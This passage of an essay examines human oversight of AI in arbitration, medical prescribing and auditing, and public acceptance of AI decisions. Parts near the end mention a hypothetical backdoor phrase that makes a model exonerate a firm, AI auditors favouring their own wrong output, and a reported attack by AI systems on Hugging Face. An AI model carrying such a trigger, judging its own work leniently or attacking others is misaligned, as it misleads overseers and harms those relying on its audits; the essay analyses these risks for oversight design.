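Only the third of these results is clearly different from zero. None of the experiments varied only the feedback, so other differences between the studies might explain the pattern. But it makes sense that an explanation would help people who can learn when to believe it and mislead those who can't.

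This is a problem for arbitration because the American Arbitration Association's arbitrator receives the system's analysis of each issue and a draft award, which work like explanations, and she will rarely learn whether her ruling was correct. The association could train its arbitrators on disputes with a known answer, like the contracts from which Hoffman and his co-authors removed a term. It could also ask them to record their own view before they open the draft, but that would take up some of the time the association promises to save.

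### Laux's case for distrusting the overseers

If human review is unreliable, requiring it by law may give people false confidence. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, argues that overseers can fail because they lack the competence to judge the system or have bad incentives. They may be bored, short of time or hoping for repeat business. He applies this to people who can change a decision before it takes effect, such as the arbitrator with her draft, and to those who can only correct it afterwards, such as auditors and appeal bodies.

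His remedy comes from democratic theory. Democracies give officials limited terms and let courts review what they do, on the assumption that some officials will be incompetent or corrupt. People can then trust the institution without trusting everyone in it. Laux derives six principles for overseeing AI from this reasoning. Public bodies should justify their form of oversight, ideally with tests showing that it works. Auditors should rotate, groups should make important decisions, and separate institutions should check one another. People harmed by poor oversight should be able to appeal or sue, and the public should be able to see how well the overseers perform.

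These principles can conflict. An auditor who rotates every two years is harder to capture but has less time to learn the system. Groups can correct their members' errors or amplify them, and Laux thinks two people are almost always too few for pooling judgements to improve accuracy. It is also much easier to test whether overseers prevent injuries than whether they make decisions fairer.

Laux says he is not arguing for an end to human control, but his demand for evidence could lead to that in some places. If a benefits agency tested its reviewers and found that they overturned more correct decisions than wrong ones, it would have to redesign the review or defend it on grounds other than accuracy.

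### Loosening review in stages

Utah is testing a way to reduce human review as evidence builds up. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a state-approved pilot in which an AI system issues new acne prescriptions from a short list of topical treatments. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the system's decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

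The system's output is therefore only advice in the first stage. From the second stage on, it takes effect immediately, and the physician can only correct it afterwards. The company remains responsible throughout. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which runs for twelve months, forbids the company to disclaim liability for medical harm caused by the system's outputs.

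The number of patients in each stage limits which error rates it can rule out. By the rule of three, 100 patients without a serious error would rule out error rates above about 3%, and 500 would rule out rates above 0.6%. A harm that affects one patient in 2,000 would probably not appear among the first 500. Missing such a harm may be acceptable for acne creams but not for heart drugs. The figures also assume that the physician notices every error, but a physician who sees the AI's choice first may approve some bad choices.

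Weekly samples catch large faults much sooner than small ones. Suppose a physician checks 20 prescriptions a week and an update makes 5% of prescriptions wrong. The first week's sample then has a 64% chance of including an error. If the update makes only 1% wrong, the chance is 18%, and the fault could easily go unnoticed for a month. The system should therefore return to an earlier stage after a major update.

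Utah had already had a dispute about this approach. An earlier pilot, run by Doctronic, renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. Its stages are larger, with physicians reviewing the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked for its immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), because a physician was still approving every renewal. That was a good reason not to stop the first stage, but the board was worried about later stages, when the system acts without a physician. The department invited the board to look at how often physicians agreed with the AI, but agreement would be better evidence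 if some physicians decided without seeing the AI's answer.

Staged review suits prescribing because patients come back if their skin gets worse. An arbitration body could also move from approving every award to checking samples, but it would learn less at each stage. It would need arbitrators to decide the sampled disputes independently and a panel to examine the differences.

### Keeping reviewers good enough to review

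Reviewers may lose their skill as the system takes over more of the work. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find precancerous growths. In colonoscopies performed without the AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so something else, such as a heavier workload, may explain part of the fall.

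A useful veto can become harmful if the person holding it loses skill. The arbitrator's veto on repair bills helps while she is right 95% of the time. If years of signing drafts lower her accuracy to 85%, the system will be right in 61% of their disagreements, and her overrides will add more errors than they fix. She may not notice, because she will feel as confident as before.

Lange thinks his view reduces this danger because users must stay alert for his four conditions. But if the conditions seldom hold, users will mostly defer, and watching for exceptions won't give them practice at the work itself. In *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*, Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues (2026) argue that "human in the loop" covers three very different ways of working with AI, with different effects on skill. An arbitrator would probably keep more of her skill if she regularly decided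 some cases from scratch and then compared her answers with the system's. The comparisons would also show whether her veto was still worth having. New arbitrators need this practice even more, since they can't learn the work by approving drafts.

### A veto that seldom improves a decision

A veto has some value that average accuracy doesn't measure. Suppose an attacker alters the system so that it awards every contractor the full amount. A reviewer who is worse than the system on ordinary cases could still notice that clients had stopped winning. If she can halt the system, she can prevent hundreds of bad awards. Giving her this power barely reduces accuracy as long as she rarely uses it, whereas regularly correcting individual awards might reduce accuracy a lot.

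A veto can also make someone answerable for the result, but only if she has the time and information to use it. Otherwise she may be blamed for errors she couldn't realistically have caught. Utah's liability rule is fairer in this respect, because the company can't use its terms of service to escape responsibility for what its system does.

The main danger of a veto is that it returns the final decision to a person whose honesty is harder to check. Parties who chose the AI system because the arbitrator gets much of her work from contractors gain little if she can rewrite any award that a contractor dislikes. They would be better protected if she could stop an award, give written reasons and send the case to a second arbitrator with no ties to either side, but could not substitute her own figure. A corrupt arbitrator could then delay the client's award but not decide it. An honest one could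 still act on her doubts, which would help even if she were no better than the system, because most of its errors are in the cases where they disagree.

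## Do people accept decisions made by AI?

People are fairly willing to take advice from an AI system, but much less willing to let one rule on their own case without a human. Studies on this measure trust or perceived legitimacy, so they help predict whether the client with the uneven floor would accept an award that no human had signed, but they can't settle whether an AI system deserves authority.

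### Two experiments that named the field

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to forecast how well business students would do, using details from their applications. A statistical model forecast the same students' performance more accurately. Some participants first saw the model's practice forecasts and how far off each one was. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or a human's, usually their own. Participants who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the human. The term "algorithm aversion" now means preferring a human's judgement to an algorithm's even when the algorithm does as well or better.

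*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reported a preference in the other direction. Participants estimated a number, such as the weight of a person in a photograph, then received advice and gave a final estimate. The advice was the same for everyone, but some participants thought it came from an algorithm and others thought it came from people. The researchers measured how far each participant moved towards it:

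weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 60 kg, is advised that the answer is 80 kg, and settles on 70 kg has moved halfway towards the advice, which gives it a weight of 0.5. On average, participants gave the advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm, a tendency called algorithm appreciation.

The two results are compatible, because Logg's participants never saw the algorithm make a mistake. Parties to an arbitration are in a similar position, since nobody tells them the correct award. But the losing party usually thinks the award is a mistake, and so may react more like the people who saw the model make mistakes.

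### Pooling the experiments

Later researchers tried to reconcile such findings by combining many experiments. Because the experiments used different scales, they converted each result to Cohen's *d*:

*d* = (average response to AI − average response to humans) ÷ standard deviation of the responses

A positive *d* means people preferred AI. If people rate an AI arbitrator's fairness at 4.0 out of 7 and a human's at 4.5, with a standard deviation of 1.5, *d* is about −0.33.

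In *AI aversion or appreciation?*, Qin and colleagues (2025) pooled 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They propose that people prefer AI only if it seems more capable than humans at the task and the task doesn't seem to need personal treatment. On average, people preferred AI when both conditions held (*d* = 0.27) and humans otherwise (*d* = −0.50).

*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle et al., 2025) combined two decades of experiments on 76,142 consumers and found that their average response to AI was negative (*d* = −0.21). Responses were more negative in transport and public safety than in business and management.

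These numbers are easier to picture as a chance. Suppose one randomly chosen person rates the human and another rates the AI. If ratings follow a bell curve, the human gets the higher rating this often:

| Finding | *d* | Chance that the human gets the higher rating |
|---|---|---|
| Qin: AI seems more capable, personal treatment unnecessary | 0.27 | 42% |
| Qin: all other cases | −0.50 | 64% |
| Zehnle: average of all experiments | −0.21 | 56% |

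The chance would be 50% if people had no preference, so even the largest of these effects leaves many people who rate the AI higher.

In one analysis in the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, people were averse to AI on tasks where it seemed more capable but personal treatment seemed necessary (*d* = −0.43). A client who sees his dispute as a matter of adding up invoices might therefore prefer an AI arbitrator, while one who thinks his circumstances are unusual might want a person. The paper's theory is that people prefer AI when it seems more capable and personal treatment seems unnecessary, but this predicts individual studies only loosely. Even when both conditions hold, the researchers' 80% prediction interval for a new study runs from −0.14 to 0.67, which includes mild aversion.

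The articles that Qin and colleagues pooled date from 2022 or earlier, before most people had used a chatbot. Zehnle and colleagues found that aversion had shrunk over time and was close to zero in the most recent years. It shrank most in judgements of AI's competence, which suggests that people's views of what AI can do have changed more than their other feelings about it. Appreciation was stronger for physical robots than for algorithms in Qin's data, but the consumers in Zehnle's data responded most negatively to robots.

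A third meta-analysis, summarised in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, distinguishes people who only evaluate advice from people who must decide whether to follow it. Those who only evaluated it rated human and AI content about equally. Those making a decision generally preferred human advice, though less so when the matter had little to do with them personally. Nearly everyone who answers a survey about AI judges is only evaluating, so real litigants may object more than surveys suggest. But Zehnle and colleagues found smaller effects in more realistic studies, so litigants may instead object less. Settling this would require research on people with real disputes.

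### The fairness gap in court

The most detailed evidence on courts comes from two experiments by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*. In the first, 1,710 Americans each read one story about a man called John Smith. He was seeking a refund for a $2,500 camera in arbitration, asking for bail on a drugs charge or awaiting sentence for manslaughter. He always lost. The researchers randomly varied three features of the story:

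- The decision-maker was either a human or an algorithm, and the story described both as highly competent.
- John either had a hearing or did not. With the algorithm, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words.
- The reasoning was either easy to follow, like a flowchart, or too complex to describe simply.

Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7, and on average rated the algorithm 0.47 points lower than the human. The gap was about the same whether the stakes were $2,500 or ten years in prison, although one would expect people to insist most strongly on a human in the prison case.

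The second experiment tested only the bail story, with 5,086 participants. The gap was 0.58 points, about a third of a standard deviation. A hearing raised ratings by 0.29 points, and understandable reasoning raised them by 0.30. Neither effect differed detectably between the human and the algorithm.

Participants rated an algorithm that offered both a hearing and clear reasoning about as fair as a human who offered neither. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting". But if the human also holds a hearing and explains the decision, the human's rating rises too, and the algorithm is again rated less fair. Offsetting therefore works only where the human procedure is poor. This is the case in many small disputes, where a hearing before a person may cost too much but an AI system could listen to both sides for hours.

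Chen and colleagues attributed 29% of the gap to doubts about the algorithm's accuracy, 27% to doubts about its thoroughness, 12% to doubts about whether it understood John's perspective, and only 2% to the feeling that he had no voice. These estimates rest on strong assumptions that the researchers could not test. If the estimates are roughly right, published evidence of accuracy should narrow the gap, although participants had already read that the algorithm was highly accurate and many evidently didn't believe it.

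The type of proceeding mattered more than who ran it. Participants rated the arbitration over the camera least fair, whether a human or an algorithm decided it. Chen and colleagues estimated a rating of 3.6 for a human arbitrator and 4.2 for an algorithm deciding bail. The stories differed in many ways, and the researchers warn that they did not design the experiment to assess arbitration. Still, the American Arbitration Association might gain more from making arbitration itself look fair than from keeping a human in charge of it.

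The researchers collected these data in 2020 and 2021, and their algorithm was much cruder than a current language model. A system that asks John follow-up questions and answers his arguments might gain more from a hearing than one that transcribes his speech.

### Human, AI and mixed judges

A newer experiment suggests that the gap has persisted as AI has improved. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, told 264 people that a legal decision came from a human, an AI or the two together. Participants rated the AI's decision as significantly less fair in its procedure and in how it treated the people involved. They viewed the joint decision much like the human one.

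The second result is weaker than it looks. If the researchers split participants evenly, each group had 88 people, and a comparison of two groups that size can reliably detect only effects of about *d* = 0.42 or larger. The experiment would probably not detect a penalty for a mixed judge even if it were as large as the one Chen and colleagues found for a pure algorithm.

If the result holds, it favours the American Arbitration Association's choice to have a human sign the award. But people's comfort with a mixed judge doesn't depend on whether the human improves the decisions. Earlier experiments found that human reviewers often make decisions worse when the system performs better than they do. Requiring a human signature could therefore make awards more acceptable but less accurate, and a court that measured only acceptance would miss the drop in accuracy.

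Germans were more accepting of an AI settling a tenancy dispute. In *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 488 people in June 2025 about a hypothetical court case between a landlord and a tenant, in which a generative AI tool mediates without a human judge. Asked whether the benefits outweighed the risks, they averaged 3.28 on a scale from 1 to 5, slightly on the side of yes. They most often named the AI's errors as a risk, followed by the lack of a human element. The main benefit they saw was time saved.

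The story leaves open who wins, which may explain part of the difference from the American experiments, where John always lost. It also doesn't specify whether the AI's solution is binding. People may be more willing to accept an AI as a mediator whose solution they can refuse than as a judge whose ruling is binding.

Kieslich and colleagues found no link in their sample between a poor opinion of the courts and support for AI. People who felt that others often disrespected or discriminated against them were no more supportive either. The main predictor of support was whether respondents thought AI recommendations were fair.

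### Chatbots and elected representatives

The most widely quoted figures on AI and government come from *How the World Lives with AI*, the Collective Intelligence Project's survey of more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. In it, 58% of respondents said they trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives, and 37% thought that AI could decide better for them than the people who represent them in government.

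Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports a survey round of about 1,050 people in which 58% trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests and 28% trusted elected officials to do so. Respondents rated the two separately and did not have to choose between them. The share who trusted their chatbot but not elected officials could therefore be anywhere from 30%, if everyone who trusted officials also trusted their chatbot, to 58%, if no one trusted both.

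The level of trust also varies with the data used. The Collective Intelligence Project's *People are relying on AI for emotional support* combines three rounds of data from 2025 and finds that 50% trust their chatbot to act in their best interests. But chatbots' high rank seems fairly stable. The Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* finds that only family doctors and public research institutions were trusted more.

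The 37% who think AI could decide better are comparing it with politicians whom most respondents don't trust. The question was also about ability, which is the first premise of the argument for deference, so these respondents might still vote against letting AI decide. Most respondents did not agree even that AI could decide better.

People trust chatbots more than the companies that make them. About 55% of respondents trusted chatbots, but only 34% trusted AI companies. *AI Trust Report 2026* (Laughlin, 2026) ranks AI as the tenth most distrusted of the 198 categories that the polling firm Morning Consult tracks, and reports that trust is falling even as more people use AI. Respondents to that poll were rating AI as an industry, which probably brings the companies to mind more than the chatbots. If an AI arbitrated a dispute, the losing party would have good reason to think about who owns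 it.

### AI inside government

*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) tested how people in the United Kingdom react when officials hand over work to AI. The 1,198 participants read short descriptions of how the government handles taxes, welfare claims and bail. Some descriptions had human officials doing the work, while others had AI doing routine parts of it and explained the benefits. The rest added a paragraph on one of three risks: that the government would come to depend on the AI, that people could not effectively challenge its decisions, or that nobody could see how it reached them.

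Reading about the benefits of AI raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale, but it also raised people's sense that they were losing control over important decisions, from 4.14 to about 4.5. So people can think a government more competent and still feel more powerless under it. When the text mentioned a risk, trust fell below the level for human officials, and the sense of lost control rose to about 5.4. Between 66% and 70% of these readers wanted the state to use less AI.

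Wuttke and colleagues expect a "failure by success", in which early gains win support for AI, governments expand its use, and people then notice the risks and turn against it. The experiment supports part of this prediction, but participants read only about the dangers of relying on AI, not about the dangers of relying on officials, who can also be hard to challenge and slow to explain themselves. If participants had read about the Horizon prosecutions, their trust in human officials might have fallen just as sharply.

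University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* describes an experiment with more than 11,000 people in eight European countries. They estimated how likely they were to face discrimination from AI systems and from human recruiters when applying for a public-sector job, in random order. People worried more about human recruiters if they had thought about AI first, and less about AI if they had thought about human recruiters first. People surveyed only about AI's faults will therefore tend to oppose it more than people who are first reminded of what human officials do.

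*Support for AI in Public Administration* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2026) found that people who distrusted their government were less supportive of AI in public administration than people who trusted it. The survey covered 987 people in the United Kingdom and 2,157 in Japan in November 2024. The link was modest. In the United Kingdom, someone with the lowest level of trust in government would support AI for simple tasks by about 0.8 points less, on a five-point scale, than an otherwise similar person with the highest. The likely explanation is that the government would be running the AI, so people who distrust officials see it as another tool those officials would control.

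Support was also lower for complex tasks. British respondents averaged 2.72 out of 5 for simple routine tasks and 2.23 for complex ones, while Japanese respondents averaged 3.08 and 2.75. Only the Japanese figure for simple tasks is above the midpoint. Judging a dispute or setting a policy is surely a complex task. Earlier British surveys that Pickering and colleagues review found that people strongly preferred AI to advise and a human official to decide.

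### The people whom the decisions affect

National averages can hide the views of the people with most at stake. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and the United Kingdom about AI in welfare decisions. Respondents chose between waiting, for example eight weeks, for a human decision and getting a faster AI decision with a 5 to 30% higher risk of wrongly rejecting the claim. Many were willing to give up a little accuracy for speed, but people who received benefits were significantly less willing than people who did not.

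People who don't receive benefits also overestimated how much recipients would trust the AI, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. A government that consulted the general public could therefore adopt a system that the public wrongly believes recipients want.

Being able to appeal to a human administrator raised trust only slightly. Many British respondents said they would prefer a human caseworker even if the AI were just as fast and accurate. Appeals are still as important, since their purpose is to correct errors, but a government that expects a right of appeal to persuade claimants to accept AI decisions will probably be disappointed.

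### Why people can trust a chatbot and resist an AI judge

These findings are consistent if trust in a chatbot and acceptance of an AI judge are different attitudes. A person who asks a chatbot whether his contractor has overcharged him is treating it as an adviser, and he can ignore the answer, ask again or switch to another chatbot. An AI arbitrator with the power to issue a final award could order him to pay $14,000 even if he disagreed with its reasoning. The meta-analysis of bystanders and decision-makers fits this distinction, because people became more cautious about AI once they had to act on what it told them.

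The surveys also ask about loyalty to the user, which a judge should not have. For example, the Collective Intelligence Project asked whether people trust their chatbot to act in their best interests. A high score on that question is not evidence that the chatbot would be an impartial arbitrator.

People may trust chatbots partly because chatbots agree with them. In the Collective Intelligence Project's surveys, 44.5% of people felt more certain of their beliefs after talking to an AI, and only 4.8% felt less certain. A judge can't gain trust this way, because most rulings disappoint at least one side. Someone whose chatbot has spent a week telling him that he owes nothing may trust AI a great deal, and be angrier as a result when an AI arbitrator rules against him.

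A person can, without contradiction, rely on a chatbot every day, believe that AI would decide better than his member of parliament, and still oppose giving it power. He might distrust the company that owns it, or think he could not get rid of it once it was in charge. These objections are more about how the AI is controlled than how capable it is, so better models won't remove them.

### What acceptance can prove

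Acceptance matters in practice because losing parties may be less likely to comply with AI rulings if they regard them as less fair. Chen and colleagues draw on the psychologist Tom Tyler's finding that people obey the law partly because they think it is fair. Suppose an AI arbitrator errs in 7% of disputes and a human in 10%, so the AI gets 30 more awards right in every 1,000. If 80% of losing parties pay promptly after a human award but only 76% after an AI award, 40 more winners in every 1,000 will have to chase their money. The more accurate system might then leave winners worse off overall. These payment rates are invented, because the experiments on AI judges measured ratings of fairness, not compliance. The size of the problem is therefore unknown, but it would probably shrink if courts enforced AI awards as firmly as human ones.

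Governments also abandon systems that people reject. In 2020 the United Kingdom withdrew an algorithm for grading school exams soon after a public outcry. In 2025 Amsterdam suspended Smart Check, an AI system for finding possible welfare fraud, after criticism from campaigners and researchers. A later evaluation confirmed that Smart Check had serious faults. But similar opposition could also make a government withdraw an accurate system that people had come to rely on, so anyone planning an AI court needs to know what the public will accept.

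None of this shows that a system deserves authority. In the Exeter experiment, people's worries about AI changed with the order of two questions, and whether a system is fit to judge can't depend on which question came first. Nor can an AI arbitrator have gained a right to rule merely because consumers have grown used to chatbots since 2022. The same reasoning protects AI from its critics. If most people thought an accurate and impartial system unfair, that would be a reason to explain it better or introduce it slowly, but it would not make the system partial. (Actual consent, as when two parties choose an AI arbitrator, is different.)

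Chen and colleagues warn that designers could use their findings to make AI courts seem fair without making them fair. An operator might offer long hearings that never affect the result, or false explanations that soothe the loser. Either would raise fairness ratings, so the deception would look like an improvement in a survey. With an AI arbitrator, testers can at least check whether the hearings are genuine by rerunning a few hundred closed cases without what the parties said at the hearing. Some awards should change. If none do, the hearings did not affect the results.

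## Is auditing a better place for AI authority than judging?

People accept advice from AI more readily than rulings, and an auditor's report is closer to advice. Auditing is also the better role for AI on the merits, because testers can check an auditor's findings more easily than a judge's, and someone else usually decides how to act on the auditor's findings. These advantages shrink when a report triggers a penalty automatically or when one AI system audits the work of another.

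### Reporting without ruling

An auditor checks an organisation's claims, for example about its profits or pollution, against the evidence and reports whether they are true. A regulator may then fine the organisation, or a bank may refuse it a loan, but the auditor gives no orders. She has epistemic authority without practical authority, like the engineer who measured the uneven floor.

Most objections about the right to decide therefore don't apply to an AI auditor. Estlund's question "what makes you boss?" is easy to answer because the auditor isn't anyone's boss. Nobody has to obey it, so Darwall's demand for accountability does not arise in the same way. The arguments that people deserve a human judge are about condemning and punishing, which an auditor leaves to others.

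Testers can also measure an AI auditor's competence by planting errors. For example, they can add 50 false invoices to a company's accounts and count how many the system finds. They have no such test for whether an AI arbitrator correctly judges a builder's delay to be reasonable. But auditing also requires judgement, such as estimating what a half-finished building is worth or deciding whether an error is large enough to mislead investors. Testers lack a reliable answer key for these judgements too.

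### When a report works like a ruling

Many loan agreements treat an auditor's doubt about a company's survival as a default, which lets the bank demand its money back, but the bank can choose to wait. Suppose software called in the loan as soon as an AI auditor reported such doubt. The company could go bankrupt without anyone having decided that it should, and the AI system would effectively have practical authority. Australia's Robodebt scheme had this fault, because it issued debts based on a calculation that should only have prompted an inquiry. The EU's Court of Justice reasoned similarly when it held that a credit score counts as a decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

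All the objections to AI judges then apply again. A regulator can avoid this by having a person decide on the penalty after the organisation has seen the auditor's evidence and answered it. This safeguard is only a formality if that person approves every penalty in seconds.

An auditor also has power over whom to examine. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the US tax authority audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although it did not consider race when choosing whom to audit. Much of the gap was among people claiming a tax credit for low earners. The study found that looking for wrongly claimed credits, rather than all underpaid tax, tended to widen the gap. The burden of these audits would have been unfair even if every audit had reached the right answer.

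### Reading every record

Human auditors usually check a sample. Suppose a building firm pays 40,000 invoices in a year and 20 of them are false. An auditor who draws 200 at random will miss all 20 about 90% of the time (0.995²⁰ ≈ 0.90). She would have to read about 5,600 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Auditors do better by picking out large or odd payments, but a careful fraudster keeps false invoices small and ordinary.

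An AI auditor could read all 40,000 invoices. If it flags 90% of the 20 false invoices and 1% of the honest ones, it will flag 18 false invoices and about 400 honest ones. A human auditor would then have to check about 418, roughly twice her usual sample, but she would find 18 frauds where she would probably have found none.

Reading every record doesn't help if the records are forged. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after €1.9 billion, supposedly held in bank accounts in Asia, turned out not to exist. The Financial Times reported that its auditor, EY, had for three years relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee instead of asking the bank directly. An AI system with all of Wirecard's files would have read the same false documents, and would have needed the power to contact the bank to check them.

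Accounting firms already use AI in audits, but there is little evidence on whether it improves audit quality. The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, reported in June 2025 that the six largest firms did not formally monitor how automated tools, including AI, affected quality. A 2022 study, *Is artificial intelligence improving the audit process?* (Fedyk, Hodson and colleagues), linked a typical increase in a firm's investment in AI to a 5% fall in the chance that a client later had to correct its accounts. But firms that invest more in AI may also be better run, which could explain the fall, and the study predates current language models.

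In 2025 Deloitte partly refunded the Australian government for a A$440,000 review of the software that penalises welfare recipients for missing their obligations. The report contained nonexistent references and an invented quotation from the court judgment on Robodebt. Deloitte then disclosed that it had used a language model for part of the work. An outside academic could find the errors only because the government had published the report.

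### An auditor that can forget

Organisations have good reasons to keep some records from auditors. Suppose two building firms settle a lawsuit over stolen documents, and each promises to delete the other's drawings and price lists. Each wants to confirm that the other has done so, but neither will open its servers to a consultant who might work for its rival next year.

Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible*, propose that an AI model could do the checking inside a sealed system, which they call a Trusted Capable Model Environment. Alder and Birch could use it like this:

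1. They agree on a model, the exact question, the files that go in and the answers that may come out. Here the only possible answers are "both kept the agreement" and "at least one broke it".
2. Each firm verifies that the system contains that model and that question, enforces those limits, and has no way to store the files or send them elsewhere.
3. Each firm loads its files in encrypted form, and the system decrypts them inside.
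4. The model compares the files and gives both firms the same answer.
5. The operator resets the system, so that nothing from the files remains.

If Birch knows that it complied and is told that at least one firm broke the agreement, it learns that Alder did, but it learns nothing about Alder's prices. A human consultant would still remember those prices, even after promising to keep them secret.

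The firms must also limit how often they ask. One yes-or-no answer reveals very little, but 20 well-chosen questions like "Is Alder's bid above $500,000?" could identify one figure among about a million (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). Asking the same question repeatedly about slightly altered files could leak information in the same way.

### What Alder and Birch would have to verify

The model must be able to recognise a stolen drawing even if someone has redrawn it, which the firms can test with planted copies. The firms also need evidence that the model has no backdoor, such as a phrase that makes it exonerate any firm that uses the phrase. Shumailov and colleagues assume that someone has vetted the model for backdoors, which is a large assumption given the limits of current honesty tests.

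To confirm which model is running, the firms could use attestation, in which a secure area of the processor issues a signed statement identifying the software inside it. Full attestation works only if the firms can inspect the model and the code, which in practice means an open model. But a dishonest firm could practise on its own copy until it found a way to disguise a drawing. Information can also leak through the time a computation takes or the power it uses. When the paper appeared in January 2025, secure modes on the leading AI processors did not guarantee that data in memory stayed confidential or disappeared afterwards, so operators would have had to isolate the machine and switch it off and on between uses.

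None of these checks would show whether Alder had loaded all its files. An employee might have the stolen drawings on a laptop at home. The firms would need another way to check, such as a right to have an outsider collect a random selection of each other's computers.

### Comparison with cryptography

Cryptographers have long had ways to answer some questions about secrets. In secure multi-party computation, several parties calculate a result together without revealing their data. For example, Alder and Birch could learn whose bid was lower without disclosing either bid. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party proves that it knows something, such as the solution to a puzzle, without revealing it.

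These methods rest mainly on mathematical assumptions, which makes their guarantees much stronger than anything Shumailov and colleagues offer. But they require a precisely defined calculation, and they need more computation as it grows. Nobody can write "is this drawing based on that one?" as such a calculation. A language model can attempt the question without one, using roughly the computation it takes to read the files.

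For questions with exact answers, cryptography or ordinary software is usually a better choice than an AI model. Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, to check whether each point on a diagram had a different colour from its neighbours. It recognised only 14% of the correct solutions. Models have improved a lot since then, but a short program would still cost less to run and be easier to verify.

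The paper also describes a regulator checking a business's promise to store customers' passwords safely. A model reads the business's code and database and can output only YES, for a violation, or NO. This limit protects the business's secrets, but a YES without an explanation gives the business nothing specific to contest. A regulator should therefore treat a YES as grounds for a human inspection, not a fine.

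### Do people lie more to a machine?

Auditors also have to question people, who may lie. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (Protte and Mir Djawadi, 2025) tested whether people lie more when a machine checks what they report. Each of 170 students at a German university drew a card numbered from 1 to 6 and privately reported the number. One student per session won €15 times the number they had reported. The researchers could tell who had lied because 95 of the 100 cards were 2s, which the students didn't know.

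The winner might then be checked. Higher reports were more likely to be checked, and bigger lies were more likely to bring a penalty. A student who drew a 2 and reported a 6 had a 60% chance of being checked and, if checked, a two-in-three chance of a penalty that cut the prize to €15. The biggest lie was therefore worth €60 on average (0.6 × €90 + 0.4 × €15), while honesty was worth €30.

Some students knew that a person would do the check, and others knew that a computer program would. In each group, only some knew the rules in advance.

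| Who checked | Rules | Honest | Lied by less than the maximum | Lied to the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Known | 52.1% | 35.4% | 12.5% |
| Machine | Known | 51.2% | 39.0% | 9.7% |
| Human | Hidden | 60.5% | 18.6% | 20.9% |
| Machine | Hidden | 42.1% | 10.5% | 47.4% |

The share of students who lied at all did not differ significantly between the groups. When students knew the rules, they lied by about the same amount to the human and the machine. When the rules were hidden, those who lied to the machine told bigger lies. The two groups with hidden rules had only 43 and 38 students, so the true gap in maximum lies could plausibly be from about 6 to 47 percentage points. The machine was also a simple program, and people might behave differently with a language model that asked follow-up questions.

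The result supports telling people how an AI auditor works. Students facing the machine overstated their card by 1.17 on average when they knew the rules and by 2.16 when they didn't. But a company that knows the exact threshold for a check can keep its lies just below it. An auditor could publish the penalties and the overall chance of a check while concealing which records it will examine. The experiment can't show how well this would work, because students were told either all the rules or none.

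### When AI audits AI

As companies use AI to keep their accounts and write their reports, AI auditors will increasingly examine the work of other AI systems, including copies of themselves. The research group Epoch AI found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that models preferred their own output to better human work. Epoch tested the models on research tasks, but an auditor with this preference might be lenient with accounts the same model had prepared.

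A model may prefer its own work because that work is better, not because the model is biased. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues, 2025) separated the two cases by using questions with checkable answers. Stronger models mostly preferred their own answers when these were correct, but they also tended to prefer them when they were wrong. Epoch's finding belongs with the cases where the model was wrong, since the human work was better.

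Testers can measure this bias in an auditor by planting errors. Suppose they put the same 200 errors into accounts kept by people and into accounts kept by a copy of the auditing model, and the auditor finds 180 in the human accounts and 150 in the model's. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 10,000 tests.

Since 2002, US law has barred accounting firms from keeping the books of the public companies they audit, so that they don't audit their own work. Regulators could likewise prohibit using a model to audit records produced by any model from the same developer. This would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but models from different developers often make the same mistakes, so people would still need to check some of the records themselves.

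### Who audits the auditor?

Whoever relies on an AI auditor also relies on the company that built it. As of late 2026, human evaluators have begun to work inside the leading AI companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is necessary because outsiders who test only the finished model miss problems that arise during its development. It cites an incident in which OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

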